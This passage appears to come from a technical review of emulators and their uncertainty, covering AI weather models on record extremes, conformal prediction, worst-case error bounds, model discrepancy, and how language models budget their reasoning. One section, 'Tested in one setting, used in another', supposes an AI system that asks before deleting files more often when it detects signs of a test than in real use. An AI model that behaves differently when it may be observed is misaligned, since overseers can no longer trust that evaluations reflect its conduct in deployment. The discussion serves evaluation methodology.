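The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. This would happen if their forecasts never went much above the old record, because they would then be about five degrees too low when the temperature beat the record by five degrees. HRES had much less of this bias, probably because the equations of physics still hold in unprecedented weather. The networks also tended to fail on the same events, so averaging their forecasts would not have helped much.

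The record test cannot show whether missing examples caused the failure, because record weather might also be harder to predict. Sun and colleagues tested the cause by retraining FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model, on different selections from the same data. One version trained on everything from 1979 to 2015. Another trained without any moment when air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. A third lost a random quarter of the data but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

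The first and third versions forecast the storms fairly well, though the pressures they predicted were usually somewhat too high. The smaller amount of data therefore did no harm. The version without strong storms barely forecast pressures below 980, while the pressure in Category 5 storms falls below 970. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. But it did as well as the others on global weather and on weaker storms.

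Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from one ocean basin at a time. A network trained without strong storms from the western Pacific could still predict some there, apparently because it had learned from the Atlantic, and on 3 of 13 storms it did about as well as the network with all the data. All the networks had also trained on deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics, but these did not help, because they work by a different mechanism. A network seems to need examples of the same process somewhere in its training data. Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model, forecast the 2024 Dubai rainstorm up to eight days ahead, though it brought about twice as much rain as any storm in the models' training data for the region. This may be because similar storms had occurred elsewhere.

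### Newer models and fairer scores

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison has a weakness that they acknowledge. It counts only the occasions on which a record fell, so a model that predicted records every day would never lose marks for false alarms. Zhang returned to the problem with a different group of colleagues in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), using forecasts for 2022. Their results for heat records were:

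| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% |

HRES missed the fewest records but also raised the most false alarms. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the days on which records fell, HRES generally did best. When they used a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, all three networks beat it at longer ranges. Neither score is neutral, and which forecast is better depends on whether a missed heatwave does more harm than an unnecessary warning. The forecasts contained similar amounts of information about extremes, and most of the difference came from how often each model predicted them. This is evidence against physics-based models being generally better at forecasting records, although Zhang and colleagues had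 also run checks that accounted for false alarms, and HRES did better in those.

All the networks in these two studies give one forecast close to an average of the possible outcomes, which will nearly always be milder than a record, whereas HRES gives one possible outcome. Wessel and colleagues avoided this mismatch by comparing ensembles with ensembles. In 2022, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. For forecasts made three days ahead, heat records occurred 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied and 1.48 times as often as the ECMWF ensemble's did. The AI models' advantage became inconsistent when Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, but it returned when they checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The study covers heat in a single year, and they say it doesn't rule out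 problems with extrapolation.

Results for storms are more mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) scored forecasts of 41 tropical cyclones from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of them. But the peak winds it predicted were too weak for much of the forecast, and the ensemble's were closer to the truth.

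In a review published in November 2026, Messori and colleagues conclude that AI models are mostly better on temperature extremes and the paths of tropical cyclones, while physics-based models are generally better on the intensity of extremes and on records. Some of the largest and most consistent gains came from hybrids, such as a physics-based forecast that a network then corrects. Only a handful of the 73 studies covered records, and nearly all of those tested networks that give one averaged forecast. The researchers excluded preprints, so their conclusion about records doesn't account for the newer ensemble results. There is strong evidence that single-forecast networks underestimate records. The best current evidence suggests that ensemble networks are better than physics-based models on heat, but not yet on the strength of storms.

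There is less evidence about emulators in the strict sense. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained a stepwise network on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a fairly simple climate model, and compared 50,000 emulated summers with 50,000 simulated ones. The network got the frequency of heatwaves wrong, even for once-in-a-decade heatwaves, of which its training data should have contained about ten. It was still good at judging which PlaSim runs were heading towards a heatwave. Paciorek and Cooley found that ACE2 can produce heavier rain than any in its training data, but nobody knows whether such rain occurs at the right frequency.

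### Weak baselines

A new method can look good because it was compared with a poor one. In a 2024 review in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim examined 76 papers that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow and claimed to beat a standard numerical method. Of these, 60 used a weak baseline, such as an inefficient method or one that was needlessly slow because it was set to a much higher accuracy than the network achieved.

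ECMWF's forecasts are a strong baseline a few days ahead, but not at every range. Decancq and colleagues compared six AI models and three physics-based ones with climatology, which predicts the average temperature for the place and time of year. Over days 10 to 15, only two of the AI models, FuXi and ArchesWeather, had a lower typical error than climatology, by 8.0% and 5.3%. The physics-based models all did worse than climatology, so beating them at that range doesn't show that an AI model is more accurate than climatology.

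At short range, Wessel and colleagues also compared the neural models with a statistically corrected ECMWF ensemble. Weather services usually correct forecasts using statistics from past errors before publishing them, and a simple correction of this kind improved the ensemble's CRPS by 14% three days ahead. Against the corrected forecast, WeatherNext 2's advantage falls from 25% to about 13%, and that of WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, falls from 17% to 3–4%. The correction also reduced the share of heat records that exceeded every ensemble member to 9–16%, about the same as for WeatherNext 2, but WeatherNext 2 still gave clearly better probabilities for records.

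Pattern scaling is a simple alternative to climate emulators. It fits a straight line between global temperature and the temperature of each region. Bouabid and colleagues note that it remains competitive in benchmarks, and they use its output as an input to their own network.

### Rare cases in self-prediction

Averages hide rare failures because common cases make up most of the average. Sun and colleagues' network, trained without strong storms, had a normal score for global weather, so a user could not have learned from that score that it would fail on Category 5 storms. Decancq and colleagues found that the ranking of models can also reverse. FuXi and ArchesWeather had the lowest errors overall, but during extreme heat their errors rose by about 30% and 40%, and AIFS did best.

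None of these studies is about agents, but the same arithmetic would apply to a self-model. Suppose an agent has made 10,000 decisions, of which 20 were unusual, such as whether to take an irreversible step or how to respond to an instruction unlike any before. A self-model that is wrong only about those 20 is 99.8% accurate. If the agent did the same thing in every routine case, a rule that always predicts the usual choice would also be 99.8% accurate. That rule is the agent's equivalent of climatology, and a self-model is useful only if it predicts better than the rule does. The unusual decisions are often the ones that the agent, or the people who rely on it, most need to predict.

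A self-model could likewise predict the agent's final answer directly, or predict the next step of reasoning and continue from there. If a chain has 100 steps, each is predicted correctly 99% of the time, and mistakes can't be corrected later, the whole chain would be right only about 37% of the time. Direct prediction avoids this buildup of errors, but it needs past decisions that resemble the new one.

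The withheld-storm experiment suggests a way to test a self-model on rare cases. A developer could remove every decision of one kind from the agent's log, fit the self-model to the rest, and see how well it predicts the removed decisions. If the storm results carry over, the self-model will predict them better when the remaining decisions came from the same kind of reasoning than when they only look similar. The test works only for kinds of decision that the agent has already faced.

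## How is an emulator's error measured, and what can the data not reveal?

Researchers usually measure an emulator's error by running the simulator at new inputs and comparing the outputs with the emulator's predictions. They cannot use the runs the emulator was fitted to, because a Gaussian process without a nugget reproduces those exactly. New runs provide good evidence about the emulator's typical error, much weaker evidence about its worst error, and no evidence about how accurately the simulator represents the world.

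### Checking predictions against new runs

*Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators* (Bastos and O'Hagan, 2009) describes a set of checks that start with held-out runs, which are simulator runs not used to fit the emulator. These runs should cover the whole region where the user plans to rely on the emulator. For each run, the user calculates a standardised error, which is the simulator's output minus the emulator's predicted mean, divided by the emulator's standard deviation. If the error bars are right, about 95% of standardised errors lie between −2 and 2.

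An emulator's mean predictions can be accurate even when its uncertainty intervals are useless. Suppose four held-out runs give temperatures of 14.2, 15.0, 13.6 and 14.8 degrees, and the emulator predicted 14.0, 15.1, 13.9 and 14.6. No prediction is off by more than 0.3 degrees. The table shows three different values for the standard deviation that the emulator could have given with these predictions.

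| Standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised errors | 10, −5, −15, 10 | 1, −0.5, −1.5, 1 | 0.04, −0.02, −0.06, 0.04 |
| 95% interval (two standard deviations) | ±0.04 | ±0.4 | ±10 |
| True outputs inside the interval | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Average Winkler score (lower is better) | 6.5 | 0.8 | 20 |

The third row shows the emulator's *coverage*, the share of cases in which the true output falls inside the stated interval. Coverage reveals the problem with the first emulator's intervals but not with the third's, which are ±10 degrees and so far wider than the range of the outputs. The Winkler score penalises both emulators. It adds the width of the interval to a penalty for each miss. For a 95% interval, that penalty is 40 times the distance between the true output and the nearer end of the interval.

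The pattern of standardised errors can help locate a fault. According to Bastos and O'Hagan, one large error suggests a local problem, which a few more runs nearby can confirm. Several errors of the same sign in one region suggest a poor mean function. Large errors close to the original runs suggest the length scale is too long, so each run has too much influence on its neighbours.

Errors at neighbouring inputs are usually correlated, so checking them one at a time can miss a serious fault. Suppose the errors at two nearby inputs should have a correlation of 0.95, and the standardised errors are 1 and −1. Each is unremarkable alone, but the pair is very surprising because errors so strongly correlated should usually have the same sign. The Mahalanobis distance measures how surprising the errors are jointly. It equals eᵀV⁻¹e, where e is the list of errors and V is the emulator's covariance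 matrix for them, and its expected value is roughly the number of held-out runs, which is 2 in this example. Errors of 1 and −1 give a distance of 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40, while errors of 1 and 1 would give 1.03.

Bastos and O'Hagan found this kind of fault in a test function with two inputs. They fitted an emulator to 20 runs and checked it on 25 more. The 95% intervals contained 23 of the 25 outputs, about as many as expected, but the Mahalanobis distance was 70.4 when about 25 was expected. The emulator's length scale for one input was too long. After they added the 25 runs and five others to the fit, the estimated length scale shortened and the distance on 30 new runs fell to 51, which was still too high, but much less so.

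Their second example was a real simulator of how a plant canopy reflects light. They fitted an emulator to 150 runs and tested it on 100 held-out runs. Its 95% intervals covered only 80% of the held-out outputs, and the Mahalanobis distance was 750, against an expected 100. From plots of the errors, they found that the simulator's output became more variable when one input rose above 700. They gave the emulator a more flexible mean function for that input, took the logarithm of the output and added 50 of the held-out runs to the fitting data. On the remaining 50, coverage rose to 94% and the distance was 64, against an expected 50.

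Held-out runs can also miss a local failure. In *The Double Emulator* (Crilly, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), the test function stays at its minimum over part of the input range and then rises abruptly. Near the rise, the true output fell outside a Gaussian process's 95% interval. A user would notice this only if some held-out runs were close to the rise.

### Conformal prediction

Held-out runs can also provide the error bars through *split conformal prediction*, which works for any emulator, including a neural network that gives no error bars of its own.

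The user fits the emulator to some of the runs, records the size of its error on n others, and chooses α, the acceptable share of misses. The half-width of the interval is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of the n errors, where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest. If that error is 0.4 degrees, every new prediction gets an interval of ±0.4 degrees.

The method requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the held-out ones, meaning that shuffling all 100 cases would not change their joint probability. This holds, for example, if all of them are independent draws from the same source. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It falls inside the interval if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. (Ties can only raise this figure.) This result requires no assumptions about kernels or smoothness, so even a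 poor emulator gets the promised coverage, though its intervals are wide.

The n + 1 in the formula also sets a minimum number of runs. A 90% interval needs at least nine held-out errors, and with exactly nine the half-width is the largest of them. A 99% interval needs at least 99.

The 90% is an average over the sets of held-out runs that the user might have drawn, so coverage for any one set can be higher or lower. Stent and Boullé (2026), in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, prove that if the cases are independent and ties have zero probability, coverage follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, where k is the rank the formula selects. For n = 99 and k = 90, its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is about three percentage points. With 999 held-out runs, the standard deviation falls to about one point.

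Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, applied the method to neural emulators of four simulated systems: a swirling flow, a buoyant fluid, a quantum fluid and a pair of reacting chemicals. They trained two kinds of network that each produce an ensemble of possible outcomes, and ran each network for 100 steps, feeding its output back in as input. The networks' original 90% intervals were overconfident, with average coverage between 34% and 87% depending on the system and the network. Coverage usually got worse as the runs went on.

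Greenbury and colleagues then made 150 new simulator runs for each system. They used about 100 to correct the intervals and kept the rest for a further check. They divided each error by the spread of the ensemble before ranking it, so that the corrected intervals stayed wider where the ensemble's predictions differed more. On the original test runs, coverage rose to between 90% and 92% for three of the four systems. But the typical interval became between 1.1 and 18 times as wide, and for two of the systems a few per cent of the intervals were wider than the whole range of the true output.

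In the fourth system, the reacting chemicals, the average coverage hid large differences between patterns. Depending on its settings, the system forms spots, spirals, mazes or other patterns. On the 48 runs kept for the further check, one network's corrected intervals had 92% coverage overall, but coverage ranged from 69% for mazes to 100% for small moving shapes called gliders. These figures are rough because there were so few runs of each pattern, but nothing in the guarantee prevents such a gap. A user who cares about mazes would need to calibrate on mazes alone.

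When an emulator outputs a whole map, coverage can also be averaged over locations. A coverage of 90% might then mean that every map falls outside its error band over a tenth of its area, or that one map in ten falls outside it everywhere. Stent and Boullé avoid this ambiguity by giving each held-out map a single score. They divide the error at each point by a predicted error, and the score is the smallest multiplier that would widen the predicted errors enough to cover a chosen share of the map, such as 95%. They then rank the scores to choose a multiplier for new maps. The resulting band has at least a 90% probability of containing at least 95% of a new map.

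The new cases must be exchangeable with the held-out runs, but not with the runs used for fitting. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024) can therefore offer guaranteed error bars even for cases unlike a network's training data, provided the user has held-out runs of the new kind. The intervals will probably be wide. Held-out forecasts of ordinary weather, for example, would not guarantee a valid interval for record heat.

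Choosing cases by their predictions also breaks exchangeability. Suppose an engineer uses an emulator to search a million designs for the one with the lowest predicted drag. The emulator probably underestimated the drag of the chosen design, so its error on that design is not like its error on a random one. An agent that picks the plan with the best predicted outcome would have the same problem.

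### How large could the error be?

Conformal prediction limits how often an interval misses the simulator's output, but not how far it misses. In *Mini-Minimax Uncertainty Quantification for Emulators*, Regier and Stark (2013, revised 2015) ask how large the error at a given input could be, even for the best possible emulator built from the same runs.

Without an assumption about the simulator, there is no limit, since a function can do anything between two runs. Regier and Stark assume that it is Lipschitz, which means that its output never changes faster than some constant rate K:

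|f(v) − f(w)| ≤ K × (distance between v and w)

Nobody knows K for a complicated program, but the steepest slope between any two runs gives a minimum value for it. Regier and Stark call this minimum K̂ and optimistically assume that the simulator is no steeper anywhere else.

Each run then limits the output at a new input w to between f(x) − K̂d and f(x) + K̂d, where x is the run's input and d is the distance from w to x. The highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits give the range of values still possible at w. The safest prediction is the middle of this range, because its error can be at most half the range's width, while any other prediction could be further off.

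For example, suppose three runs give f(0) = 0.2, f(1) = 0.8 and f(2) = 0.8. The steepest slope between them is 0.6. If the function is never steeper than that, its value at 0.5 must be exactly 0.5, because it has to climb at the maximum rate to get from 0.2 to 0.8. At 1.5, it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.1, so the safest prediction is 0.8, which could be off by as much as 0.3. Under this assumption, the uncertainty is greatest where the known outputs are flat.

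Regier and Stark applied the bound to 1,154 runs of the Community Atmosphere Model that varied 21 settings. Each run took several days on a supercomputer. The output was the heat radiation travelling upwards from the Earth, averaged over the globe and ten simulated years. It was typically about 233 watts per square metre. They scaled every setting from 0 to 1 and defined the distance between two combinations as the largest difference in any one setting. The steepest slope was 34.68.

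With this definition, no combination is more than 0.5 from the centre of the box, so a single run there would leave a worst-case error of half the slope K, or 17.34. The 1,154 actual runs left a worst-case error of 20.95, so for this purpose they were no better than one well-placed run. Regier and Stark prove that this holds even if the true K is larger than the optimistic value used here. The worst-case error for the 1,154 runs would still be at least K/2, which is the worst-case error for one central run.

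This is because a 21-dimensional box has about 2.1 million corners, and most are far from every run. The variation in the outputs did help, since the worst case would have been 26.95 if every run had given the same output. But adding enough runs to fix this would have been impractical. Regier and Stark calculate, using ordinary straight-line distance, that guaranteeing an error below half the observed slope could take over 100 million additional runs.

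### Typical errors and worst cases

Scientists who use emulators can reasonably reply that the worst case is unlikely. It requires a function that fits all the runs and then departs from the prediction as fast as the slope limit allows, and real programs rarely do this. Regier and Stark's own tests support the reply. They fitted a Gaussian process to 110 of the climate runs and used it to predict 1,043 others. The average error was 1.03, about 0.4% of the typical output, and the largest was 6.73, a third of the theoretical worst case.

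The bound also treats all 21 settings as equally influential, although usually only a few matter much. If only five mattered, the box would in effect have 32 corners, and 1,154 runs could cover it well.

Regier and Stark answer both replies. The 1,043 test runs were themselves far from many corners, so they are weak evidence about the errors there. A scientist may know that some inputs hardly matter, but this is difficult to verify for a program too complicated to analyse, and dropping an input that does matter introduces an error of unknown size.

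The problem extends beyond a few extreme corners. Regier and Stark calculated the largest possible error at 10,000 random points in the box. With 95% confidence, its average over the whole box is at least 12.4, about 5% of the typical output. This figure averages the worst case at each point, so it does not estimate the average error. The twelvefold gap between 12.4 and the measured 1.03 mostly reflects how much emulation relies on simulators being better behaved than anyone can prove from the runs alone.

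Many inputs do not always make the bound large. Regier and Stark give another example with 21 inputs, a cone whose height is the distance from the centre. Just 43 runs halved the worst-case error compared with one run, because the outputs at the centre and the edges differed enough to constrain the function. A Gaussian process fitted to those runs had an average error of 0.02 at 100,000 random points, but its error was 0.38 at one point outside that sample. The predictor with the smallest worst-case error would have been off by at most 0.25 anywhere.

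A small bound is not reassuring by itself, because K̂ may be far too low. For a standard function for water flow through a borehole, 1,000 well-spread runs gave a steepest slope of 367. Regier and Stark used the function's known formula to work out that the true maximum slope is between 944 and 1,200.

The kind of error that matters depends on how the emulator is used. A scientist who averages its predictions over a million combinations of settings mainly needs the typical error to be small, and held-out runs are good evidence of whether it is. But if an engineer needs to know what happens at one extreme combination, they should run the simulator at that combination.

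An agent's log of past decisions has the same limitation. It can show that a self-model is usually right, but not that it will be right about a new combination of circumstances. The Lipschitz assumption is also less plausible for decisions than for climate models, because decision rules with sharp thresholds have no finite K.

### The gap between the simulator and the world

Even a perfect emulator only predicts the simulator. The standard way to describe the remaining error comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), which uses data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia as one of its examples. In simplified form, their equation is:

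z = f(x) + δ(x) + noise

Here z is a measurement of the real system under conditions x, and f(x) is the simulator's output for those conditions. The *discrepancy*, δ(x), is the difference between the simulator's output and what really happens. The noise is measurement error.

A scientist who uses an emulator's prediction in place of the simulator's output f(x) adds the emulator's error to the discrepancy between the simulator and the world. More simulator runs reduce the emulator's error but not the discrepancy, which only observations of the world can reveal.

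The terms are hard to separate because measurements give only their sum. Separating them is hardest when scientists also want to use the measurements to estimate an unknown setting of the simulator, θ. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) demonstrates this with a simple machine. In theory, the machine produces work equal to θx, where x is the effort put in and the true value of θ is 0.65. Friction wastes some of the effort, so the work actually produced is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x).

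If scientists ignore the discrepancy and fit a straight line to measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, they get the wrong answer, and more data makes them more confident in it without correcting it. With 11 measurements, O'Hagan's estimate of θ was 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91, it was 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. With unlimited data, the estimate would be 0.565 with no uncertainty.

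Adding a discrepancy term removes the false confidence but does not identify θ, because for any value of θ, some discrepancy makes up the difference exactly. The table compares two values of θ.

| Effort | Actual work | Theory with θ = 0.65 | Discrepancy needed | Theory with θ = 0.55 | Discrepancy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.30 | −0.12 | 1.10 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.60 | −0.43 | 2.20 | −0.03 |
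| 6 | 3.00 | 3.90 | −0.90 | 3.30 | −0.30 |

Measurements at efforts up to 4 fit both explanations perfectly, and any number of further measurements in that range would too. This ambiguity doesn't harm predictions within the range, because they depend only on the sum. O'Hagan modelled the discrepancy as a Gaussian process and found that predictions at an effort of 1.5 were good and improved with more data.

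The method fails outside the range of the measurements. Far from them, the Gaussian process returns to its prior mean of zero, so the prediction becomes the theory's output alone. At an effort of 6, this would be 3.90 or 3.30 in the table. Both are too high, and more measurements at efforts below 4 don't help.

Knowledge about the discrepancy improves the chance of estimating θ correctly. Friction should make no difference at zero effort and waste more as effort increases, so O'Hagan's model requires the discrepancy to start at zero and then fall. To extrapolate, the scientist also has to know how the discrepancy behaves where nobody has measured it.

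### Tested in one setting, used in another

A similar problem arises when developers test an AI system in one setting and release it into another, though this parallel is an inference and does not come from the emulation literature. Let f(x) be how often the system takes some action in response to request x during testing, and z how often people observe it doing so in use. The discrepancy δ(x) is then the effect of the change of setting. In use, conversations may be longer, the tools may be different, and the signs that would let the system recognise a test may be missing.

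Suppose that in tests, a system asks for confirmation before deleting files 98% of the time, and an emulator predicts this figure exactly. If the system asks only 90% of the time in use, the prediction is wrong by eight percentage points, although the emulator has no error on the tests. More tests would not reveal the difference. A conformal interval based on the test cases would not account for it either, because the cases that arise in use are not exchangeable with the test cases.

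Unlike O'Hagan's scientists, developers can repeat a request from real use in the test setting and observe f(x) directly, which separates the emulator's error from the effect of the setting. Finding out why the setting matters is harder. The system might have only a weak habit of asking, which signs of a test strengthen, or it might have a strong habit that impatient users override. Both explanations fit the 98% and the 90%, but they imply different behavior when an impatient user appears in a setting that looks like a test.

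To separate them, developers could vary one feature at a time, for example by sending the same requests with and without signs of a test. This would give them knowledge about the discrepancy, as understanding friction does for the machine, but only for the features they thought to vary.

The same applies to an agent that learns to predict itself from a log of its own behaviour. If the log comes entirely from tests, the self-model describes how the agent behaves in tests. Language models are often overconfident, and conformal calibration could correct the self-model's confidence, but only for cases like those in the log.

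## When should the costly computation be run after all?

Running the simulator at an input removes the emulator's error there, but every run uses part of a limited budget. A scientist with an uncertain prediction can skip the run and carry the uncertainty into the final answer, make the next run where it will help most, or let the emulator propose answers and use the simulator only to check them. Each option involves choosing which computations to carry out, as an agent must when it reasons about its own reasoning.

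### Carrying the uncertainty into the answer

Scientists often use an emulator to work out which settings of a simulator fit a measurement, because the usual methods need too many simulator runs. *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (Roberts, Dietze and Huggins, 2026) reviews ways to do this. The simplest is to treat the emulator's mean prediction as if it were the simulator's output. This is common, but it tends to give biased and overconfident answers.

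For example, suppose a measurement is 10, with a standard error of 1, and two settings, A and B, are equally likely beforehand. The simulator has already run at A and returned 10.5. It has not run at B, where the emulator predicts 13 with a standard deviation of 3. If the scientist treats 13 as the true output, B's probability falls to about 1%, because 13 is three standard errors from the measurement. But the simulator's output at B could easily be 10 or 11, in which case B would fit well.

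Roberts and colleagues compare two ways of allowing for this. One averages the likelihood, meaning how well B fits the measurement, over the outputs the simulator might give at B. For normal distributions, this adds the emulator's variance to the measurement's (1 + 9 = 10), and B's probability becomes 19%. The other works out B's probability for each possible output and then averages those probabilities, which gives about 13%.

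The methods differ because averaging the likelihood gives extra weight to possible simulator outputs that match the measurement. That is reasonable if the simulator describes the world accurately. If it doesn't, a poor guess at the simulator's output can gain weight by matching the measurement by chance, so Roberts and colleagues recommend averaging the probabilities by default.

The choice matters more when the emulator predicts the logarithm of the likelihood, as many do. The average likelihood is then exp(s²/2) times the likelihood at the emulator's mean prediction, where s is the emulator's standard deviation. This factor is 1.6 when s is 1, 90 when s is 3 and about 270,000 when s is 5. In one of the review's examples, nearly all the probability ended up at the input where the emulator was least certain, although the emulator seemed to fit well.

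### Choosing the next run

Carrying the uncertainty forward gives a more honest answer, but not a more precise one. For that, the scientist needs more runs and a rule for choosing them. A popular rule when searching for the input with the highest output is *expected improvement*. If b is the best output so far, a run at x improves on it by f(x) − b, or by nothing if f(x) is lower. For an emulator that predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the average improvement is

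(μ − b)Φ(z) + sφ(z), where z = (μ − b)/s.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. Suppose the best output so far is 10 and there is time for one more run.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted output | 10.2 | 9 |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 | 2 |
| z | 2 | −0.5 |
| Chance of beating 10 | 98% | 31% |
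| Expected improvement | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The rule chooses B, although B will probably turn out worse than the current best. A will almost certainly bring a small gain, while B brings an average gain of about 1.3 when it succeeds.

The best way to choose runs depends on the aim. A scientist who wants to know which settings fit a measurement should choose runs that reduce uncertainty about those settings. It is better to choose a run by how much it would reduce uncertainty at all other inputs than by how uncertain the emulator is at that input. The second rule tends to send runs to the edges of the input space, which may not matter. A Gaussian process makes the first rule easier to apply because its variance depends only on where the runs are, so the scientist can calculate how much a run would reduce the variance before making it.

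Supercomputers often carry out many runs at once, so inputs are often chosen in batches, but the highest-scoring inputs may be nearly identical. One remedy is to choose the best input, update the emulator as if the simulator had returned exactly the predicted output, and then choose the next input. When the batch finishes, the real outputs replace the predicted ones.

### Choosing which computations to do

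The same reasoning applies to an agent's own thinking. In 1968, James Matheson pointed out that a decision-maker could choose computations by how much they should improve the decision, and I. J. Good independently proposed this for chess programs. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory, *rational metareasoning*, in their 1991 paper. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for the computing used. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. Developers face a similar decision about whether to stop an unpromising training run early.

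A computation that cannot change the decision is therefore worthless, however much uncertainty it removes. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with three possible actions. The risky action is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and the moderate one either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in each case. The value of the third is known. Before acting, the agent can check exactly what the risky or the moderate action is worth, but each check subtracts 0.2 from its result. The table shows the agent's expected result, after any deduction, if it makes at most one check.

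| | Known action worth 0 | Known action worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Check the risky action first | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Check the moderate action first | 0.80 | 1.175 |

If the known action is worth 0, checking the moderate action is pointless, because even if it turned out to be worth only 0.25, it would be at least as good as the alternatives. If the known action is worth 1, the same check becomes the best option, because the agent would switch to the known action whenever the moderate one turned out to be worth 0.25. An agent therefore can't give each computation a fixed score and always run the one with the highest score.

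An agent that looks only one step ahead can also undervalue a computation. When the known action is worth 0, checking the moderate action seems to lose 0.20. But if the result is 0.25, the agent can go on to check the risky action, which raises the expected result of the whole plan to 1.01, slightly better than acting at once. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever a one-step rule continues computing, the best possible rule does too, but the one-step rule may stop too early. In a test with 25 options, the one-step rule soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice, even when several together might have.

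They also prove that the best rule carries out, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the first column of the table, perfect information would raise the expected result from 1.00 to about 1.31, so the agent should make at most 1.6 checks on average.

These ideas improved a program that plays the board game Go. Hay and colleagues changed how it chose which moves to simulate, and let it stop early and save unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulated games per move on a small board, the new version won 64% of its games against the original.

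### Do language models ration their thinking?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and each token (a word or part of a word) takes computation. To use its tokens well, the model has to predict how many a problem will need and whether it will succeed.

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested how well 20 language models could plan which problems to attempt with a limited number of tokens. Each model first attempted every problem once, which showed whether it could solve the problem and how many tokens it used. It then received sets of up to about 30 of these problems, with half the tokens it had needed for the whole set. Without solving any of them, it had to list which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to give each. A score of 0 means the plan was no better than attempting the problems in random order, and 1 means it was as good as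 a plan made with full knowledge of the first attempts.

The average score was 0.10 when the token allocations were advisory and −0.60 when they were binding, meaning that a problem given too few tokens earned nothing. The binding test is harsh because the random ordering did not have to set any allocations. The token counts also came from a single attempt, and a second attempt might have used a different number. Even so, giving each problem an equal share of the budget, with the same problems in the same order, recovered 57% of the difference between the two scores. The models' detailed forecasts of their own token use were therefore a worse basis for setting allocations than an equal split.

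In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let seven models adjust as they went along. Each model took exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions with a single token budget, and could skip questions or return to them. The number of points a question was worth had almost no effect on how much effort the models spent on it. They mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared.

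Fan and colleagues also estimated which questions offered each model the most points per token. In the ten-question exams, 59% of the questions that the models worked on were among the best choices, exactly the share expected by chance. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with a generous budget. When asked to plan, the models spread their effort over more questions but didn't choose better ones. On the longest exams, all seven models scored lower than when they answered each question separately with an equal share of the budget, though answering questions separately also removes distractions.

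Both tests used models older than the strongest ones at the end of 2026, and other results suggest that the skill can be taught or added. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to begin each answer by choosing no reasoning, brief reasoning or long reasoning. Its answers became 41% shorter on average, while its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports that an agent with an explicit step for deciding what to work on next outperformed direct control in every matched comparison at the main budgets. The comparisons covered four benchmarks and three frontier models.

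### The cost of deciding what to compute

Estimating the value of a computation is also a computation. An agent that wants to use its time perfectly should therefore ask whether the estimate is worth making, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes this as an infinite regress and a reason to look for a different theory of limited reasoners.

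Even the first step of the regress can take too much computation. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that choosing the best computations is often harder than the original problem. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that three such choices are computationally hard. One of them is how to divide thinking time among several problems, which is similar to what Fan and colleagues asked their models to do.

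Russell and Subramanian propose that the designer look for the program that performs best overall on a given machine, rather than require the agent to find the best computation at every moment. That program might use a crude rule, such as "stop after ten seconds", if anything more careful would take too long. The designer still has to find the program, but can do most of that work beforehand, and the agent can reuse the result for many decisions.

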